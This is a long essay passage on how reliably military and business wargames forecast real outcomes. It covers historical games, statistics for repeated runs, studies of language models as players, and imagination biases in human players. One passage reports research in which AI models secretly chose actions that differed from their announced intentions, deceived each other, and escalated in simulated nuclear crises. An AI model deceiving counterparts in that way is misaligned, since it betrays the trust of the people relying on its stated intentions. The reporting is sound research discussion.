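The people in charge gave several reasons for the reversal. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that an adjudicator said the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. Kernan told Van Riper that he was playing out of character. But Kernan also told Zenko that he had little choice, because he needed a fleet for the landing that came next. Only the first two reasons concern how a real war would go, and both are open to dispute.

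#### When a restart makes sense

Kernan did have a practical problem, because the paratroopers and Marines had left their normal training for the landing and were available for just 36 hours. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes the general case for a restart made by General Peter Pace, who was the second most senior officer in the US armed forces. He argued that if Red kills a commander on the first day, the commander can spend the next 13 days "doing nothing", or the organisers can bring him back and get 13 more days of experiment out of him. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) argues that it makes sense to learn from a surprise, reset and continue, because such exercises aren't held to find out who wins.

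This argument is convincing for training. A pilot who crashed a flight simulator in the first minute would be allowed to restart rather than made to sit there for the rest of the hour. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue, told Zenko that the sinking of his fleet had taught everyone a great lesson. He later set up at least 20 red teams, groups whose job is to think like an opponent.

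Joint Forces Command also wanted to test its ideas about future warfare, and its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the most "extensive and realistic assessment" of those ideas to date. A test can still be useful after a restart. Everything that follows becomes a conditional forecast of what would happen if the first attack failed, and the organisers can report it alongside the original result.

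The control group's actions after the restart are much harder to justify. From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions straight to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red had to put its air defences in the open and wasn't allowed to shoot at the aircraft carrying the landing force. When Blue was too weak to attack four disputed islands, the control group told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue also couldn't find Red's commander in the simulation, so the control group scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

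Limits in the organisers' equipment influenced some rulings more than military judgement did. Van Riper's team wanted terrorists to shoot down an airliner carrying American troops. The control group refused, saying that the computer handling the troops' deployment was short of memory and nobody could stop or change its schedule.

In one case, the control group produced the evidence for an idea the exercise was supposed to test. Blue had a new database for analysing its enemy, and its commander praised a planned raid as a sign that the database worked. Van Riper reports that the information for the raid came directly from a cell in the control group, whose staff later reworked the operation to connect it to the database.

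Other results depended on weapons that wouldn't have existed. Blue fired 117 ship-based interceptors at Red's ballistic missiles, but the Navy would have owned only 50, even if those had arrived a year early. In an exercise the year before, the umpires told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although the Blue commander had never known where they were. The umpires had assumed that future sensors would find them.

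Van Riper wasn't neutral, as he disliked the new ideas and had set out to beat them. But he rated several of the exercise's faults as minor, and the 752-page official report supported his main complaint, stating that the organisers had restricted Red until "the end state was scripted". Immediately after the exercise, though, senior officers had told the press that it had validated every major concept. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, take a harsher view. Anderson was on the Red team, and he and others use the exercise to teach students how not to run a wargame.

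### Germany, Vietnam and Ukraine

The landing simulated in Millennium Challenge never happened in a real war, so its result cannbe compared with a real one. Some other games took place shortly before the wars they simulated.

In late 1940, General Friedrich Paulus directed map games of the German army's plan to invade the Soviet Union. The games suggested that the invaders would have to stop for about three weeks near the Dnieper, several hundred kilometres into Soviet territory, to let supplies catch up before advancing on Moscow. They also suggested that the German forces would be stretched thin as the front widened.

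Germany invaded on 22 June 1941. The army group heading for Moscow reached Smolensk, on the upper Dnieper, in July and halted at the end of the month. The games had been roughly right about where the advance would run into trouble. But the army group didn't begin its main attack on Moscow until 2 October, partly because Hitler had sent many of its tanks elsewhere, and it never took the city.

The planners' biggest error was in their starting assumptions. They had expected about 200 Soviet divisions, but on 11 August Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary that they had already counted 360. The high command acted on part of the games' findings by planning a supply pause, but it went ahead with a campaign that depended on destroying most of the Soviet army before the pause began.

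The American Sigma games seem to have been more accurate. Schneider recounts that one of the 1964 games ended with more than 500,000 American troops in a long war they weren't winning. The real number peaked at about 543,000 in 1969. In a second game that September, bombing North Vietnam failed to make its leaders give up, and the sustained bombing campaign that the United States began in March 1965 failed to do so too. The United States went ahead with the bombing even though influential officials who had taken part in the games were still in government.

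General LeMay's complaint that the umpires had misjudged the bombing deserves more respect than it usually gets. The umpires had to decide how North Vietnam's leaders would react to bombs, and if the umpires had shared LeMay's beliefs, the game would have supported him. The war suggests that their judgement was better than his, but it didn't fully test his view, because he wanted a heavy attack from the start and President Johnson escalated gradually. The games deserve more credit for anticipating how the United States would keep adding troops, because the players could act that out.

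Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a team at the US Marine Corps University played out the opening of such an invasion. James Lacey, Tim Barrick and Nathan Barrick described the game in War on the Rocks about a week after the invasion began. As in the war, the Russian side attacked from several directions and met stubborn resistance. The resemblance is impressive, but the first results from the battlefield were already in the news when the account was published, so hindsight could have shaped it. There is no public sign that any government changed its plans because of the game.

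Older games about Ukraine were sold to the public before the events they dealt with, so anyone can check them. In *Millennium Wars: Ukraine*, a board game from 2003, Russia sends perhaps 150,000 troops and NATO immediately commits a force of the same size. Writing in 2020, Curry called the game's assumptions about scale completely wrong, because the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014 had mostly involved small units. Two years later, Russia invaded with a force that most estimates put at between 150,000 and 190,000, which made the game's Russian figure look fairly accurate. Its assumption about NATO was still wrong, because NATO sent no troops to fight.

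Brian Train published another commercial game, *Ukraine Crisis*, on 16 March 2014, at the start of the conflict. He soon added airfields at Kyiv and Odesa, redrew the map around Sevastopol and gave players more options that didn't involve fighting. He later described the original as "half right and half wrong". These two were hobby games, as Curry acknowledges, so they are only indirect evidence of what armed forces were playing in secret.

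### Why this isn't a hit rate

A success rate calculated from Sigma, the German games and the 2003 board game would be meaningless, mainly because the way games become famous skews the sample. Sigma could count as a success and the German games as half a success, but the score for the 2003 board game would depend on the year it was judged.

Suppose armed forces play 100 games about future wars, and 30 turn out to be right about the most important question. Because a correct warning makes a good story, historians retell 20 of those 30 but only five of the 70 that were wrong. A reader who counts the published cases will find 20 successes out of 25 and conclude that wargames are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

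Scandals can distort the record in the other direction. Midway and Millennium Challenge are famous because senior officers overturned the umpires or the simulation, so they are poor evidence of how often that happens. The choice of example matters even for a single army. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes German games about the 1940 invasion of France, in which Lieutenant Colonel Ulrich Liss, an expert on Western armies, played the Allied commander. The games produced a daring plan that worked. A critic of wargaming could instead cite Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union a year later.

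Secrecy hides many of the other cases. Curry found that most of the Cold War games about large-scale operations are lost, still classified or otherwise unavailable. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), releasing Van Riper's report took eleven years and reviews by five agencies, even though the game had been in the newspapers since 2002.

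Even when the records are available, people can disagree about what counts as a match. Jones writes that Van Riper's report foreshadowed the challenges the United States would face in Iraq in 2003. That is true if it means that a weaker enemy would use cheap and unexpected methods, but so do weaker enemies in many wars. The game's most striking result was the loss of an American fleet, and nothing like that happened off Iraq. A fair comparison needs a prediction that was written down before the event and is specific enough to be proved wrong.

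A game can also lead planners to change the plan it tested, which makes the game as hard to score as a business wargame that a company acts on. After the Naval War College's 1933 game, the US Navy gave up its direct route across the Pacific, so historians can only guess how the original plan would have gone.

### Caffrey's successes and Curry's errors

Matthew Caffrey, who coordinated wargames at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, is one of wargaming's best-known advocates. According to Curry, Caffrey's 2019 history *On Wargaming* gives many examples of games that helped armed forces develop equipment, tactics and strategy, and argues that wargames can save lives. Caffrey's earlier *Toward a History Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (2000) compares games to the simulated patients on whom student doctors practise, and says wargames have produced both "life saving insights and fatal mirages".

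A British unit that studied submarine warfare from 1942 to 1945 provides some of the strongest evidence for the accuracy of wargames. Its staff used accounts from escort ships to re-enact recent German attacks on convoys, working out where the submarines must have been and which response would have had the best chance of catching them. They taught the new tactics to escort commanders, then used reports from sea to check how well the tactics had worked. Because there was always another convoy, the staff could find out within weeks that a rule was wrong and correct it. Games about a war that may come in ten years can't be checked and corrected this quickly.

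Curry's earliest example of an error is from 1896, when the British Army told umpires in its rules that a frontal cavalry charge against artillery would bring heavy losses but "should not be considered impracticable". The Light Brigade had suffered heavy losses in such a charge four decades earlier. Curry also argues that the professional games of the Cold War missed a decisive weakness in the Soviet army. By his figures, a Soviet tank division needed about 1,500 trucks to keep an attack supplied, but before 1973 it had 250. He calculates that an invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had resisted.

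If Curry is right, a great many officers spent years practising against an opponent who couldn't have kept going. But the war never happened, so his estimate can only be compared with another estimate. He found the problem while playing a hobby wargame that tracked supplies, which is a point in favour of wargames, or at least of those that include supply. He could examine only the games that had survived and been released.

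Curry concludes that professional games have been flawed "more often than not" in much of what they assessed about future wars. His evidence doesn't fully support this, because he chose examples instead of counting errors in a representative sample. An error in the rules also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. For example, two games can have different rules for a tank gun and still both show that a road is too narrow for the army that needs it.

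Caffrey and Curry can both be right, since a commander may still learn something that saves lives from a game with bad numbers. Curry has the stronger case on accuracy, because anyone can compare two rules and see that one gives a tank a 6% chance and the other 96%, but it is very hard to show that a navy won a battle because its officers had played a game. His examples should make people distrust numerical results such as losses and rates of advance unless the designer has tested the rules against real fighting.

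Neither provides a hit rate, and nobody else seems to have published one for wargames. Curry calls for comprehensive studies comparing large samples of past games with what happened afterwards. Rohrer (2023), in *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, says that most wargaming in military training has no statistical component and is not claimed to be valid in the real world. He suggests having students play the same battle separately many times, then comparing the spread of results with the real battle. His example is modelling the fighting at Kharkiv in the Second World War and in 2022.

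Rohrer's idea would work best with battles that haven't happened yet, because a designer who knows the result can keep adjusting the rules until the game reproduces it. Armed forces could start with the games they already run, by having umpires record their first ruling on every important move, any later change and the reason for it before each game ends. If Ugaki had done this, historians would know whether he restored the *Akagi* because he expected the bombers to miss or because he needed the ship.

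## Repeated runs and language models as players

If students play the same battle many times, as Rohrer suggests, the spread of results shows how much depends on luck, but not whether the game resembles a real battle. Repetition is also expensive, because every run needs a new group of people. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play hundreds of runs without human players.

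Researchers have found that language models make some of the same choices as human players but differ on many others. Nobody seems to have shown that having models act out a conflict predicts its outcome better than asking a model what will happen.

### What a few runs can establish

Suppose that all five runs of the battery exercise, rather than four, had ended with both firms waiting. Arden's managers might treat that ending as almost certain. But if its chance in each run were only 48%, five in a row would still happen about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025). By the usual statistical convention, 48% is therefore the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 48% to 100%. When all of n runs end the same way,

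lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

| Runs, all with the same ending | 95% interval for the chance of that ending |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 24 | 86% to 100% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% |

The managers' actual result, four runs out of five, has an interval from 28% to 99%. Even these wide intervals assume that the runs are independent. If the same six people play all five, they will remember the earlier runs, and the organiser will learn less than from five independent runs.

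The intervals also apply only to the game as written. Besides the assumption about the March tests, all the runs of the battery exercise share an umpire and the same sort of player, and an error in any of these pushes every run in the same direction. Suppose the game really does end with both firms waiting 80% of the time, but the true chance is 50%. The forecast's typical error combines this 30-point gap with the luck of a small sample:

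typical error = √(0.3² + 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

The managers' error is about 35 percentage points with five runs and 30 with 500. The extra 495 runs remove nearly all the error due to chance, but the managers are still almost as wrong as before, and the larger number of runs makes their estimate look more reliable than it is.

To find a shared error, the organiser has to change whatever the runs have in common. Arden would learn more from a second umpire, or from a version in which one battery fails its tests, than from another hundred runs of the same game. In Green's Artists' Protest, combining the groups didn't help because most of them had made much the same mistake.

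### The Taiwan invasion game

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes one of the best-known recent wargames, about a Chinese landing on Taiwan. CSIS ran it 24 times, which is a lot for a game with human players. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, according to Cancian and Heginbotham's online summary. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) reports that the endings ranged from a quick Chinese defeat through a long stalemate to a Chinese victory. The military news site Task & Purpose called the game's estimate of losses a "prediction".

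However, CSIS played its base case in only three of the 24 runs and changed the assumptions in the other 21, according to Vermilion China's blog post *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. Some versions were more pessimistic, some were more optimistic, and in one Taiwan fought alone. Even if all three base runs had ended the same way, the interval for the probability of that ending would run from 29% to 100%.

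It would also be a mistake to turn "most scenarios" into a probability. Imagine 12 runs with assumptions that favour the defenders and 12 with assumptions that favour China. The invasion fails in 11 of the runs that favour the defenders and five of those that favour China, so it fails in 16 out of 24, or 67%. But if the assumptions that favour the defenders have only a 25% chance of being true, the chance of failure is

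0.25 × 11/12 + 0.75 × 5/12 ≈ 54%

The 67% depends on how many runs the designers decided to give each set of assumptions.

Changing the assumptions is still a better use of 24 runs than repeating the base case, because it shows which assumptions matter. Vermilion China highlights the conclusion that Taiwan's troops must be willing to fight. If they don't slow the Chinese advance, American forces won't have time to destroy the landing fleet. A planner can learn from this what to investigate, but the players couldn't find out how real Taiwanese soldiers would behave. The players were retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials, according to Military Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*. The United States was also heavily involved in every version except "Taiwan alone", so the game provides little evidence about whether an American president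 would decide to fight.

CSIS relied on written rules rather than referees' judgement. This makes the runs easier to compare, but any error in a rule recurs every time the rule is used.

Other games about the same war have reportedly ended differently. The US military keeps the results of its own games secret, but The Washington Times (2023) reports that analysts and organisers have said China often wins them. The military may design its games to expose American weaknesses, so this doesn't show that CSIS was wrong, but it does show why agreement between runs of a single game can be misleading. Nobody can check either set of games against a real invasion unless China launches one.

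### How a language model plays a game

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives. To make one play Brook, the organiser would send it a role prompt giving its role as Brook's chief executive and the firm's budget and goals. The organiser would then add the state of play, for example that Arden has just announced a June launch, and a list of permitted moves.

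The model replies with a move, such as asking the regulator for a compulsory standard, and usually gives reasons. Other copies of the model choose moves for Arden and the regulator. A rule book, a person or another model then determines the results, and the organiser's program adds them to the state of play and prompts the models for their next moves. After the final round, the program clears everything and starts a new run.

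The runs differ because the language model normally picks its words partly at random. If the organiser switches this randomness off, 500 runs may be little more than copies of one run.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built a game in which eight countries controlled by language models chose from a fixed list of actions on each of 14 simulated days. Another language model acted as umpire by summarising the consequences, so any mistaken pattern it had learned about wars could affect every run.

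Language models appeal to military planners because they allow many more simulations than people alone could run, as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The same paper reports that one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, escalated far more than another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, found a similar spread in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Drinkall doesn't claim there was a correct number, but an organiser who used only one of these models could get a precise answer that differed from the other model's by a factor of almost four.

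As in the experiments with human teams, comparisons between versions of a game can be more reliable than the absolute numbers. In the simple game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. When the models could message each other, 42.5% of games ended in conflict, compared with 65% when they couldn't. Every game with a fixed end resulted in conflict. The models differed greatly in how readily they attacked, but the main effects appeared within each model. This is better evidence that messages reduce fighting between models than that any real crisis has a 42.5% chance of war.

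### Do models choose what people choose?

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to people and to three older OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president on a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where a carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. In the second move, the players learned that a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews. In the simulated games, a single model wrote the conversation of a whole six-person team and then gave the team's decision.

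The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. But with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the researchers could easily have missed a gap of 15 percentage points. Both people and models responded to whether China seemed to want to escalate, but not to how accurate the weapon was.

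The conversations were very different. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to their decisions. This is a serious problem for forecasting with role-play, because an organiser can't learn what a cautious leader will do from a player that behaves the same way when told to be reckless.

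Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. They gave the models the same briefings and lists of actions that American MBA students had used in four simulations about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%.

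Each choice had between three and six options, so someone picking at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The models may therefore have done no better than chance in the second round. But the samples are small. The best second-round score comes from 45 decisions, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 49%.

The study also seems to have recorded only about one student decision for each choice, so the results can't show how often two groups of students would have agreed. If groups often disagreed, matching one group 54% of the time would be quite good.

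The models were most like the students in the wildfire simulation and least like them in the Arctic one, where the United States and Europe were disputing Greenland. When the models explained their choices, they mostly wrote about stability and cooperation and reasoned little about opponents. If this pattern holds more widely, models will be least suitable as substitutes for people in disputes between rivals, where Green found that acting out the roles helped.

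#### A nuclear tournament without people

Models that favour cooperative explanations in one game can still play ruthlessly in another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention, and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match that intention. Both sides moved at once, choosing from options that ranged from surrender to nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

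The models often deceived each other, and they responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne had no human players to compare with the models, and he argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

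Payne's results also show how little a few runs can establish. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline, then lost all three with one. Someone who had seen only the first three might have concluded that Claude was the better player. If the two were evenly matched and deadlines made no difference, a complete reversal would happen about once in 32 times. This is some evidence that deadlines matter, but Payne tested three pairs of models, so a reversal was more likely to turn up by chance in at least one pair, and the games also covered different crises.

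### Matching the players and matching the world

A model could imitate human players very well and still be a poor forecaster. If it makes the same choice as a group of students 90% of the time, but the students match real governments' choices only 30% of the time, the model can match the governments at most 40% of the time. When a model disagrees with the students, its choice might also be the correct one. Lamparth, Solopova and their colleagues measured only how closely models resemble players.

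To measure accuracy, researchers have to compare the models' decisions with real ones. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. Models playing its members studied economic data, debated and voted, and their decisions matched the committee's for 93.75% of the meetings in 2023 and 2024. The committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, so this is presumably 15 out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to nearly 100%. Always predicting "no change" would have been right for nine of the 16.

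*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision* (2025) reports a less favourable result from a longer test, with an F1 score of 0.48 (1 is perfect) across 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed events, so it isn't directly comparable with FedSight's accuracy. The models did better when they debated. Without debate, they predicted "no change" too often. This resembles Green's finding that interaction helps, although a committee that shares a goal is very different from two sides in a conflict.

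#### When the model already knows the ending

These meetings all took place before the researchers published their results, and newspapers had reported every decision. A language model may have learned the outcomes from its training text and may repeat them while appearing to forecast, a problem researchers call leakage.

Green could discard the answers of people who recognised a conflict, but a model may draw on its training data without any visible sign. A model playing the Nurses Dispute today might have been trained on Green's own papers, which report that the two sides compromised. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research finding that telling a model to pretend not to know the outcome doesn't reliably solve this problem.

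Li and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using a war that began after the models' training had ended. They chose 11 moments in the Middle East conflict between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers. For each moment, they gave the models only news published up to then. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving several parties, and early on they tended to predict that the parties would quickly contain the conflict.

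The models in this study reasoned about the war directly and didn't play the governments involved, so the study provides no evidence about role-play. The researchers also reconstructed the timeline after the events, so hindsight could have influenced which questions they asked, even though the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training.

Another partial remedy is to disguise past events, much as Green did with Deltaland and Midistan. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in five real stories, including the American dispute over TikTok, and shifted all the dates. They then had three other models try to identify the original events, and reworked or rejected any story that a model recognised. Restoring the real names and dates raised the accuracy of the models' probabilities by only one point out of 100 on average. Either memory helped the models little,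 or they recognised some of the events despite the disguises.

### Playing it out or just asking

*SocietyBench* also comes closest to directly testing simulation as a forecasting method. Wang and colleagues compared the language model Doubao with MiroFish, a program that uses Doubao to simulate a society of characters and bases its forecasts on what they do. On a scale where always answering 50% scores about 50, Doubao scored 63.4 on its own and 63.1 with the simulation. A system in which several copies of Doubao debated the questions scored 60.5. GPT-5.5 scored 75.0 without any simulation, so using a better model made far more difference than adding a simulation.

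The result is disappointing for simulation, but it covers only one program and five past events. A simulated crowd is also quite different from a few opposed parties trying to reach a decision.

Other research suggests why playing a situation out might not help. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. The best model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but 20.8% of the time when given only one player's. On turns with a lot of interaction, no model did better than a crude rule that carried out that one player's orders and assumed that everyone else did nothing.

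A model simulating a conflict has to predict the other parties' moves on every turn, and Ni and colleagues found that errors built up when models predicted several steps ahead. But a simulation can get many steps wrong and still reach the right outcome. For example, two simulated firms might spend a year disputing the wrong issues and still end up waiting for the same standard as the real firms.

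*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models predicted real events better when researchers asked them directly than when they had to predict by writing a narrative script. Writing a script differs from role-play because a single model writes the whole story and nobody has to respond to an opponent. The models in that study are also more than a year old.

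No published study appears to have scored role-play by language models against direct forecasts from the same models on events that hadn't yet happened. Such a study would be feasible, because researchers already run live tests of direct forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes one that takes 30 questions a day from Polymarket, an online betting market, about events due to be settled the next day. Questions about disputes between a few identifiable parties would take longer to collect and resolve.

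For a fair comparison, researchers should give both methods the same model and the same description of each dispute. If they run the role-play 100 times, they should also average 100 direct forecasts, so that role-play has no advantage from more attempts. If role-play were right 60% of the time and direct forecasts 30%, roughly the gap Green found with people, about 40 disputes, each counted once however many times it is run, would usually be enough to detect the difference.

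## What playing through a scenario does to the players' own forecasts

Human players remember a game after it ends, and it may change what they think will really happen. An exercise can therefore produce forecasts through its players as well as its results. Arden's organiser counts how many runs end with both firms waiting, and Arden's sales manager, who spent the day playing the regulator, may leave convinced that a compulsory standard is coming. When language models play instead, the organiser's program can clear everything between runs.

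A player's new belief could be an improvement if play taught her something about regulators. But experiments have found that people think an outcome is more likely simply because they have imagined it. In one set of studies, experts who worked through possible futures gave them probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. None of these experiments involved a wargame, so they show a risk for players but not its size.

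### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked some of a group of 97 students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did, although the exercise had given neither group any new information about the candidates.

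In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major game at the end of the year. However, the two groups predicted similar numbers of wins, so imagining an outcome doesn't change every related forecast. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined. This made no further difference, so people apparently don't need an argument for an outcome to start believing in it.

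*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes similar experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter from 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe than those who hadn't.

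In the cable study, imagining changed what people did as well as what they believed. If Arden's managers play out a June launch and become keener on it, the launch becomes more likely and they would be right to raise their forecast, although their enthusiasm won't affect whether a battery passes its tests.

Imagining an event repeatedly can make it seem more plausible than imagining it once, at least if the event is emotional. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine 90 events in their own futures, each involving a person, a place and an object they knew. The next day, the students imagined some of the events once and others four times, then rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5. Unpleasant events averaged 2.27 when imagined once and 2.77 when imagined four times, while pleasant events averaged 2.47 and 2.81. The smaller difference for neutral events, 2.66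 versus 2.79, could easily have been due to chance.

After one round, the students considered emotional events less plausible than neutral ones. After four, they rated emotional and neutral events about equally plausible, although nothing had happened to make an emotional event, such as an argument with a friend, more likely. These ratings suggest a problem with using the same players for several runs, because someone who has played through four tense battery fires may start to regard a fire as an ordinary risk. However, the ratings aren't probabilities, and nobody could check them against events.

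#### Why it happens

The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Someone who has just imagined a Carter victory can easily picture it again. Szpunar and Schacter found some support for this. The students whose plausibility ratings rose the most also tended to report larger increases in how easily they could imagine the events, how detailed the events seemed and how strongly they felt about them. But these correlations don't establish which of the changes made the events seem more plausible.

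In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such experiments, Koehler proposed instead that people imagine an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits what they know. This changes which evidence they look for and how they interpret it, and they neglect the alternatives. Koehler argued that any task that requires people to treat a claim as true makes them more confident in it.

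If he is right, wargames have a particular problem with technology. Arden's players spend a day acting as though both batteries will pass their factory tests by March, because that is the scenario's premise. They may leave more confident that the batteries will pass, even though the game gave them no evidence about batteries.

Players don't believe everything they act out. Sherman and colleagues report that imagining an event can make it seem less likely if people find it hard to picture. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) link belief in an imagined event to how well it fits what people know about their own lives. Contact Energy's executives dismissed their own role-play because it didn't match their idea of how companies behave. A game about an unfamiliar technology could therefore make players too sceptical of it if they struggle to act it out.

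#### Explaining a second outcome

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports a simple way to remove the bias, found in an experiment with 307 students. The students read files on a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each firefighter's answers to a test of preference for risky or cautious actions. Both had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the files showed no relationship between taking risks and success.

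The students then estimated the correlation between risk-taking and performance as a firefighter on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive number meant that risk-takers make better firefighters. Students who hadn't explained anything averaged 0.32. Those who had first explained why risk-takers might do better averaged 0.65, and those who had explained why risk-takers might do worse averaged −0.17. The groups were about equally confident in their answers.

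Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their averages were all between 0.26 and 0.33, regardless of which two relationships they explained or in what order. For Arden, this suggests asking the players to work through a different ending before they forecast. That ending should be believable, because Hirt and Markman found in a later experiment that the remedy depended on how plausible people considered the alternative.

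The second explanation only brought the students back to the estimate of people who had explained nothing. Since the files showed no relationship, the 0.32 probably came from what students already believed about firefighters. Removing a game's effect on forecasts would likewise leave players with the opinions they held before it.

### A convincing story with five steps

Players remember a run as a story, and stories create a separate problem. Suppose the sales manager remembers the following one, in which each step is 80% likely if the earlier steps have happened:

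1. Both batteries pass their tests.
2. Arden announces a June launch.
3. Brook asks for a compulsory standard.
4. The regulator opens a consultation.
5. Both firms decide to wait.

The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Someone who judges the story by its typical step will think it is about 80% likely. Adding a newspaper report about the fire at the test site can only lower the chance that the whole story happens, because one more thing has to happen. But the report gives the regulator a reason to act, so the longer story may be more convincing.

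A conjunction error is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events in it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group gave higher estimates, even though relations would be suspended in every case where both events happened.

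The chance that both firms wait can still be well above 33%, because this ending could come about in other ways. For example, the regulator might set a standard without Brook's request. An organiser should therefore ask players how likely the ending is, however it comes about. If the question describes what happened in the game, players may give a high probability to a sequence of events that will almost certainly never happen exactly that way.

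### Tetlock's experiments with experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock describes testing what happens when experts imagine many futures. He had them work through scenarios for Canada, including several ways the country could break up, and for Japan's economy. Consultants sell exercises like this as a cure for overconfidence.

According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, even though only one of the outcomes could happen. In Tetlock's view, each story was so vivid that the experts found it increasingly hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

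The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. It adds that the experts inflated their probabilities more for futures involving change than for the status quo, and that more detailed scenarios increased the inflation.

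An organiser could divide every probability by 1.58 to bring the total back to 100%, but the forecasts would still be distorted. In an invented example, an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays together and 10% for each of three ways it could break up. After the exercise, she gives 74% to staying together and 28% to each kind of break-up, a total of 158%. Dividing by 1.58 gives a 47% chance that Canada stays together and a 53% chance that it breaks up, up from 30% before the exercise. Since Canada stayed together, her Brier score for a break-up worsens from 0.09 to 0.28.

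#### The open-minded specialists

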